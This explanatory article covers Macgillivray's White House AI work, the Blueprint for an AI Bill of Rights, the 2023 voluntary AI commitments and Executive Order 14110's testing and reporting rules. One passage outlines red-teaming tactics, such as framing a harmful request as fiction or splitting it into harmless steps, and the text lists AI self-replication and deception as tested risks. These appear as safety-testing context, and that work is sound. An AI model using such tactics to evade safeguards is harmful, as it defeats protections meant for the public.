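# Alexander Macgillivray and the 2023 AI voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

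## What Macgillivray did at the White House before he left in June 2023

Alexander Macgillivray, a lawyer and technologist, was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer under President Biden from December 2021 until 8 June 2023. He has since written that, while in government, he worked on the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that seven AI companies announced at the White House on 21 July 2023. No known source credits him with drafting Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

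Macgillivray was deputy general counsel at Google from 2003 to 2009 and general counsel of Twitter from 2009 to 2013, according to Lamar Johnson of the trade site MeriTalk. At Google he created the job of product counsel, a lawyer who works inside a product team, according to *Alexander “amac” Macgillivray*, a biography from Data & Society, a research institute on whose board he once served. At Twitter he also ran trust and safety, which deals with abuse on the platform. He was a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama from September 2014 to January 2017, with a portfolio of internet policy, intellectual property and big data, as WashingtonExec (2014) reported. He then co-founded Alloy, a data nonprofit, and worked on Biden's transition team before returning to the White House.

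### An advisory office without a chief

Macgillivray worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which houses the chief technology officer's team. Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office also coordinates policy between agencies and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review federal research spending each year. Its staff can write frameworks, bring agencies and companies together, and try to persuade them, but OSTP is not a regulator. Bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforce the law against companies, and in 2023 OMB was responsible for issuing guidance on how federal agencies should use AI.

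Biden nominated no chief technology officer during Macgillivray's time on the team, so Macgillivray, the second-in-command, did the job. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023) described him as having "effectively" run the team, and he told an audience in March 2023 that he led it. The team also housed the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI priorities under a mandate from Congress, so AI was a standing part of his work, alongside privacy, broadband, wireless spectrum and cryptocurrencies.

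### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The main AI document from his time in office is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a 73-page white paper that came out on 4 October 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems and backs each one with cases of harm:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and be prepared to withdraw it. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a commercial model to predict sepsis. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue".
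- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Designers should check for unjustified differences in how a system treats people of different race, sex, age or disability, and correct them. One company's hiring tool learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's".
- Data privacy. A system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and people should have a say in how others use it. A public housing authority put facial recognition at the entrance to a housing complex to assist the police, who received video of residents and visitors alike.
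- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system affects them, and why it produced the result it did. An older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded home care, and the client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court disclosed that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a mistake. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative, which shut many of them out.

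OSTP states at the front of the Blueprint that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and that its principles may not suit some law enforcement and national security work. At a 2022 Brookings event, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Harlan Yu of the civil rights group Upturn said the disclaimer "extremely troubled" him because those are the areas where people most need protection. He still thought the Blueprint was a major step, but that its value would depend on what agencies did next.

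Some agencies had more power to act than others. Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher, told Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool but has no power over the vendor that built it. The administration announced a set of agency actions alongside the Blueprint, and the White House's launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), called these actions "only a down payment".

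It is hard to establish how much of the Blueprint is Macgillivray's work, partly because the project began before his appointment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write it, told Hendrix that he joined OSTP in May 2021. That October, Alondra Nelson, who headed OSTP's science and society division, set out the plan in an op-ed. Macgillivray arrived in late December, a little over nine months before the Blueprint was published. In a speech on 6 March 2023, which the White House published as *Remarks of Alexander Macgillivray at the State of the Net Conference* (2023), he said that the team he headed and Nelson's division had led the development together. He did not say which parts, if any, he wrote himself.

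### Why a document older than ChatGPT still suited him

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out, and within months most discussion of AI policy focused on systems of that kind. The Blueprint still applied because OSTP had written its principles to cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. "Automated system" covers nearly any use of computation to make a decision, help with one, or otherwise interact with people, regardless of the system's method or size.

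Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix in October 2022 that he preferred "automated systems" because the meaning of "AI" that month "could change by November, 2022". ChatGPT was released that November. Five days later, at the Brookings event, Sorelle Friedler, another OSTP official, gave the same reason, saying that engineers keep changing their technical choices, so OSTP had defined the scope by impact.

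In his March speech, Macgillivray acknowledged the talk of sentient machines and "future doomsday scenarios", then turned to harms he said were already happening: AI that unjustly rejected women's job applications, software that falsely accused students of cheating, and algorithms that denied Black Americans lifesaving care. He also ranked AI with the internet and cell phones, called its potential risks huge, and joked that no chatbot had yet tried to steal a government employee's spouse. But he started from the people a system affects, which is the core of what people call a rights-based approach to AI policy.

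The Blueprint's approach works best where a system shapes a decision about somebody. It covers a landlord who screens tenants with a chatbot just as it covers one who uses an old scoring formula. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use. OSTP wanted developers to test a system for its intended use, in conditions close to deployment, and warned against assuming that results from one use apply to another. A company whose model has thousands of possible uses cannot test all of them this way before release, and by the spring of 2023 the White House most wanted to talk to such companies.

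### The meeting of 4 May 2023

On the evening of 3 May, a senior official briefed reporters about a meeting with four chief executives the next day. The reporters could not name the speaker, but the press aide referred to the official as "she", so it was not Macgillivray. In the transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), the official calls the Blueprint "an important anchor" and argues that dealing with present harms would also lay the basis for handling more powerful technology later. One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official did not answer yes or no. She said that many of the companies had spoken about their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfill those pledges".

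The administration announced three measures on the morning of the meeting (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*, 2023). The National Science Foundation put $140 million into seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. OMB promised to publish draft guidance that summer on the government's own use of AI and to invite public comment. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. These were not the same seven companies that made the July commitments. The testing was a form of red-teaming, in which people look for a system's flaws by trying to make it fail or do harm. The testers were to explore how well the models matched the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal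 standards agency.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google then met Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. Biden dropped by and told the executives that AI "has enormous potential and enormous danger", as MeriTalk reported. He also asked them to educate the administration on what protections society needed.

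According to the White House readout (2023), officials asked the companies to model responsible behavior and put safeguards in place, in line with the Blueprint and the risk framework. The meeting covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate and verify that a system is safe, and how to secure systems against attack. The July commitments addressed all three subjects. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep talking to the administration, which was the firmest promise the White House reported from the meeting.

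The readout does not list Macgillivray among the participants, but he may have prepared the meeting or sat at the back of it without being named. Apart from Harris and Raimondo, every official on the list held the rank of Assistant to the President, and Macgillivray was a Deputy Assistant, one grade lower.

### Rules that outlast a technology

Five days later he gave the keynote at the opening of a new AI center at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The agenda, *Launch Conference* (2023), lists a 45-minute slot for him. According to MeriTalk, he said it was too soon to describe what OMB would require of agencies, but that the government already had the Blueprint and the risk framework to build on. He said the Blueprint had come out before the recent wave of generative AI, "and yet, all of those same things hold really well today". The "gold standard" for lawmakers, he concluded, was to write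 laws and regulations that would last as the technology evolved.

The standard is attractive, but the Blueprint is an easy case for it. A principle such as "systems should be safe and effective" can remain relevant through almost any change in technology because it doesn't specify who must do what, and when. A binding rule has to specify those things, and some ways of doing so quickly become outdated. The October 2023 executive order tied some of its duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, a measure that is somewhat informative about the technology of 2023 but may be much less so about that of later years.

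### His departure, and the evidence for his part

Macgillivray's last day was 8 June 2023, six weeks before the companies announced their commitments. He wrote on Twitter that it had been "a huge privilege" to work at the White House again, thanked Prabhakar, and did not announce a next job. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who was already a deputy chief technology officer, took over. By the time she spoke at the State of the Net conference in February 2024, her title was Principal Deputy, and she called him "my predecessor" in her talk (*Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, 2024).

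While in office, Macgillivray said that he led the chief technology officer's team. He said the team had developed the Blueprint with Nelson's division and had published a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the big technology companies the data and tools to build advanced systems.

Data & Society's biography goes further, listing the Blueprint, the research resource and "the Biden AI CEO convening" in his portfolio. This is a good reason to think he had some responsibility for the May meeting, but it doesn't show whether he proposed the meeting, organized it or briefed the people who attended. The biography from his time in office, IAPP's *Alexander Macgillivray*, gives his titles and earlier career but mentions no AI projects.

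Reporters described his role as more direct when he left. Bloomberg Law wrote that he "helped write" the Blueprint. MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down* credited him with leading much of OSTP's work on AI, including the Blueprint and the recent initiatives on research and on Americans' rights and safety. FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs* credited him with leading the White House's push for algorithmic transparency. These credits fit the position he held, but each is only a sentence or a clause and doesn't describe his day-to-day work.

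No known draft, memo, calendar or other document shows whether Macgillivray wrote any particular passage of the Blueprint, or exactly what role he had in the meeting of 4 May. The evidence for his part in the commitments is what he wrote later. There is no evidence that he helped draft the executive order, which Biden signed almost five months after Macgillivray left.

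## The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight promises at the White House about how they would test, protect and describe their most powerful AI models. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made almost the same promises on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined them in July 2024.

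### From the May meeting to the July announcement

Ben Buchanan became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, the month Macgillivray left. A year later, he told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that Biden and Harris had brought in the chief executives in May 2023 "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". He said the White House then worked with the companies on the commitments, which the companies brought back in July. If he remembered correctly, the 4 May meeting had a more specific purpose than the White House readout suggested at the time.

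Some of the commitments' content is older than the 4 May meeting. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss cybersecurity and urged them to consider watermarking AI output, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies the same month to ask for stronger internal security and better documentation. Warner (2023) later wrote to the seven signers that their promises matched many of his requests. After 4 May, the companies asked for another meeting on cybersecurity threats, which the White House hosted. The administration also consulted 20 other countries while developing the commitments.

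Macgillivray was in office for the first five of the eleven weeks between the May meeting and the announcement, so he could have helped to plan the commitments or write early drafts. The final text mentions Claude 2, which Anthropic released on 11 July, so somebody probably revised at least that line after he left. His essay *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024) mentions that he worked on the commitments but does not describe the work. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, with leading the effort that produced them. Common Sense Media had just hired Reed, so it may overstate his role.

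### Red-teaming before release

The companies' first promise was to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders. A tester picks a harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and tries to get the model to provide it. She may ask outright, present the request as fiction, or split it into steps that look harmless one at a time. Then she judges whether the answer would help a real attacker more than a textbook would. The developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and the testers try again. Employees know the system well and can start early, while outside specialists bring knowledge that the company may lack and have less reason to be lenient. Red-teaming can't prove that a model has no flaws left, because testers might miss some.

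The companies agreed to do this for every major public release within the commitments' scope. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, lists five areas for special attention:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- the model's ability to find or exploit software vulnerabilities
- its use of tools, including control of physical systems
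- its capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

This is fairly specific for a voluntary document, but it sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark, and a company may release a model that does badly on the tests. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies did not explain how test results would affect release decisions. It was also unclear whether outside experts would test the finished model or an earlier version that might still change.

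The White House also did not settle who the outsiders would be. The public testing at the DEF CON hacker convention was one example, but beyond that NPR found no clear outline of who would do the checks or how they would be selected, according to its story *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, carried by Michigan Public. Outsiders can check whether the safety reports that the companies promised to publish cover all five areas, but they cannot see any test that a company left out.

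### Sharing information

In the second commitment, the companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Their firm promise was to set up or join a forum that develops shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information, but this wording doesn't require anyone to share it. The companies also agreed to engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate".

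Sharing is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on a competitor's model. Companies had some reason to fear that antitrust law would restrict it, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease that fear. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for such sharing. Outsiders can easily check who belongs to the forum, but most of what its members tell each other is private.

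The September signers agreed to slightly looser wording, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). They would share information only in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality agreement as a reason not to share it. They also had to give attention to the listed red-teaming areas only where these were relevant to the model's capabilities and use.

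### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take them back. Ee and O'Brien cited warnings from senior US officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal model weights.

The companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These steps are concrete, but the companies named no security standard and did not specify what kind of attacker these measures should stop, even though measures that stop a disgruntled employee may do little against a foreign intelligence service.

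The commitment also allows a company to publish its weights, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models. The White House said that companies should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks, but it gave no rule for deciding. This is probably the hardest of the eight commitments for outsiders to check, because a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief.

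### The remaining five

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reports of flaws from outside | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding unsafe behavior, or add AI to an existing bug bounty program | Whether the program exists and which flaws it covers |
| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of a file's origin), and a tool that recognizes the company's own output | Whether the tool recognizes a given file |
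| 6. Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limits, suitable uses, safety tests and societal risks of each significant new model | Whether a report exists and covers these subjects, but not whether it is complete |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritize work on bias and privacy, empower trust and safety teams, protect children | Very little, since the promise has no amount, deadline or measure |
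| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and the training of students and workers | Whether some such project exists, which for a large company it nearly always will |

The sixth commitment matters most to outsiders, because the public learns red-teaming results through the reports it calls for. Buchanan said in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published long reports with their major systems. In its summary of the fifth commitment, the White House promised that users would know when "content" was AI-generated, but the detailed text covers only audio and visual material, so it excludes AI-written propaganda.

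### Which models, and for how long

The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the promises about testing and reporting did not apply to any product already on the market, or to a later model that only equaled GPT-4.

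The text provides no way to measure overall power, and the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover practically every major model released in 2026, but if the frontier moves with each new release, they do not cover a model that ranks second in power.

Warner objected to the limit in August 2023. He asked the seven companies to extend all their promises to less capable models, which more people use and can therefore produce the most frequent cases of misuse. He also wanted new promises aimed at consumers, such as preventing sexual images made without consent. The September text changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own best. This made sense for a company well behind GPT-4, to which the July wording might never have applied, but it still exempted every model the new signers had already released.

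The commitments have no end date, but the companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether the issues are similar enough, so a company might argue that a European or state law had already released it from the commitments. David Morar and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America foresaw a long wait for American legislation and argued in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) that companies should set themselves stricter limits in the meantime.

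### Could anyone enforce them?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days that the White House had described no way to hold the companies accountable. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. Morar and Trivedi made a similar complaint and wanted deadlines, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. They also noted that civil society groups would be consulted only when the companies saw fit.

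Other critics thought the promises could do harm. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) judged them much weaker than bills then before Congress and warned that opponents could use them as a reason to delay those bills. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because they can shape the rules to their benefit, while newcomers have no say.

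The administration agreed that the commitments were not enough and called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use every lever the government had, but acknowledged in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that holding companies accountable would take legislation. Macgillivray later wrote that the commitments were important but did not remove the need for broader regulation. Brandie Nonnecke, a Berkeley policy researcher, argued instead in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that they might be the strongest measure available in the United States. She wrote that a law forcing companies to open their models and data could conflict with the First Amendment, as a Maryland law on political advertising had.

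I find the stopgap defense reasonable for 2023.

The commitments were a stopgap whose value depended on what replaced them, and Executive Order 14110, which built on them, lasted less than fifteen months.

Another reply is that the promises stopped being purely voluntary once the companies made them in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and states have nearly identical powers. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC could therefore challenge these pledges if they proved false or misleading. OpenAI strengthened any such case against itself by republishing the full list on its own site, in *Moving AI governance forward*. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the FTC had also warned companies that sell access to AI models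 to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", though that warning mainly concerned customer data.

This argument works for some of the promises. If a company announced that outside experts had tested a model and they had not, the FTC could compare the statement with the facts. It would have no such facts to compare with a promise to "prioritize" research. To count as deceptive, a claim must also be material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC repeated this standard in a proposed policy of July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A company could argue that its promise of an insider threat program is not material because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The FTC would also first have to learn that a company broke a promise, which is difficult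 if the company discloses little.

### What 16 companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the signers had disclosed. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero if the evidence was too weak or the researchers found none. They used documents available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

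OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The abstract of the published version gives an average of 54%, and the results section gives 53.3%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 44.6%. The July signers had slightly more time, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

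Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right because the other five companies, none of which got full marks on the three indicators, could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 21%. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider threat program.

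These scores measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. A zero on weight security may mean that a company protects its weights badly, protects them well without saying so, or has few weights of its own to protect. A zero is more informative for bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on bounties too.

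High scores can also mislead. The commitment on marking audio and images averaged 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot measure whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway.

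### Do the companies still keep them in 2026?

There is little evidence on whether the companies have kept the commitments since Trump revoked the executive order. The revocation did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. In early 2025, Amazon wrote in a response published by the Brennan Center (2025) that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments", and mentioned red-teaming and content provenance. This is Amazon's own account, and Amazon is one of 16 signers. The scores from Wang and colleagues stop at the end of 2024.

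An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a separate framework to guide how AI developers engage with the government, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Because that framework is also voluntary, it is probably not the regulation that would end the 2023 promises.

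## Executive Order 14110 and its testing and reporting rules

In the summer of 2023, the White House was planning federal action on AI while also seeking voluntary commitments from companies. On 20 June, twelve days after Macgillivray left, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* (Boak, 2023) reported that the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was developing a set of federal actions and that top officials were meeting two or three times a week. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one section required AI developers to report to the government.

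### Who shaped the order

Biden and Zients had put Bruce Reed in charge of AI strategy, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Ben Buchanan worked in Zients's office, and the host of a December 2024 CSIS event credited him with leading many of the administration's AI policies (CSIS, 2024). On the Thursday before he signed the order, Biden reviewed it with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, according to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023).

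Barack Obama advised them. He and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June, and Obama then met industry leaders, academics, civil society groups and members of Congress. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) credit him with helping to draft the policy, but the aides they quote describe meetings and advice and do not attribute any passage to him.

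None of these three news reports mentions Macgillivray. Early planning may have overlapped with his last weeks in office, but no known source shows that he took part.

### Which models the order covered

The reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. Its training generally uses self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no labels from people. Many chatbots of 2023 met these conditions.

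The remaining condition concerns danger. The model must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. The order gives three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
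- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. This is sensible, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can often train its safeguards away. But nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, and the government wanted to hear about training runs that companies were still planning. The order therefore applied the reporting rules to "potential" dual-use foundation models and, for the time being, identified them by the amount of computation used in training.

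### Did companies have to run tests?

The order defines red-teaming broadly enough to include tests for discriminatory output and unexpected behavior as well as for the potential for misuse.

Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. NIST also had to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build tools to evaluate whether a model's output could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The July commitments included none of these measures. However, section 4.1 did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance.

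Section 4.2 did bind companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring regular reports on three subjects:

- Training. What the company was doing or planning, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights. Who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- Red-team results. How the model performed, and what the company had done about any problems.

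The reports on model weights could have filled a gap in the voluntary commitments, since a company can tell the government in confidence how it protects its weights.

Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but not to run tests, though the Mercatus Center, a research center critical of the order, described it as imposing both requirements. Until NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain risks, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Once the guidelines existed, companies would report results from "relevant" tests based on them. One could read this as assuming that every company would test, but the section doesn't explicitly require it. Section 4.2 also set no pass mark and gave the government no power to delay a release.

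In practice the difference may have been small. A company with a leading model would not have wanted to tell the Commerce Department that it had never checked whether the model could help make a biological weapon, and the largest developers had already promised to check. The order's interim list of risks closely follows the one in the July commitments, from biological weapons to self-replication, but leaves out bias and discrimination.

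Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. These rules relied on emergency economic powers, a different legal basis from the one for the developers' reports.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and computing clusters the reporting rules covered, and to update that decision regularly. Until it decided, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order includes no reason for the lower threshold, but a specialized biology model could probably be dangerous at a much smaller size than a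 general chatbot.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Such a cluster needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the general threshold, or about 12 days at full speed. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the cluster needs about 29 days.

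| Training run | Operations | Time at full speed | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 days | 6 days |
| General threshold | 10^26 | 12 days | 29 days |

By this estimate, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, used about a fifth of the threshold amount of computation. The threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. Through the cluster rule, the government would have learned who had enough hardware to train one in about a month.

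Chips can do many more calculations per second with short, imprecise numbers than with long, precise ones, but the order counts both kinds the same. The same cluster might therefore be above or below 10^20 operations per second depending on which kind its owner counts.

### How the threshold aged

By 2026, developers could build much stronger models than GPT-4 without reaching 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post citing a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the figure covers both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for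 success. Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. Some of his evidence concerns how well a model predicts text after initial training, before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical on that measure, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. This shows how much a developer can gain after initial training, though it does not directly compare computation.

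If the order had survived with its interim threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report on most of its 2026 models, though it might have had to report on the strongest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the threshold might have missed fewer of its competitors' models.

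Even so, 10^26 was a defensible choice for 2023. Computation is a convenient trigger for early reports because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only later. The order also told Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, and a lower one would have helped. A threshold of 10^25, for example, would have covered GPT-4. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended that threshold for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese trade report.

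But a lower threshold will go out of date too if algorithms keep improving, and McCandlish argues that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The 10^26 threshold could meet Macgillivray's standard that rules should outlast a technology only if somebody kept revising it.

### What the order took from the Blueprint

The order names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the steps it builds on, and in one place it turns the Blueprint's advice into requirements. Section 10.1 told OMB, the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. It lists six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework, for OMB to include where appropriate:

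- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- telling people that the agency is using AI
- monitoring the system once it is in use
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when AI contributes to a decision against them

Agencies had been free to ignore the Blueprint, but OMB's March 2024 guidance, memorandum M-24-10, gave them until 1 December 2024 to adopt its minimum practices or stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

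The clearest documented connection between Macgillivray's work and the order is the Blueprint, which his team helped to develop. The order reused some of it after he had left. This doesn't mean he had any say in how it was used.

The requirements applied to agencies, and only indirectly to the companies that sold them AI. A landlord or private employer had no new duties under section 10.1. The order also pushed some agencies to address harms the Blueprint had described. For example, it gave the health department a year to set up a program for identifying clinical errors caused by AI, including errors that harmed patients through bias. Police and border agencies remained a difficult case. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI was one of the biggest challenges within the government.

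### A wartime law for AI reports

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report their test results, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president ensure American industry can meet national defense needs. The Mercatus Center objected that section 4.2 stretched the act beyond its text and history. The objection is understandable, because a continuing duty to tell the government whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself is quite different from a survey of how many shells a factory can produce.

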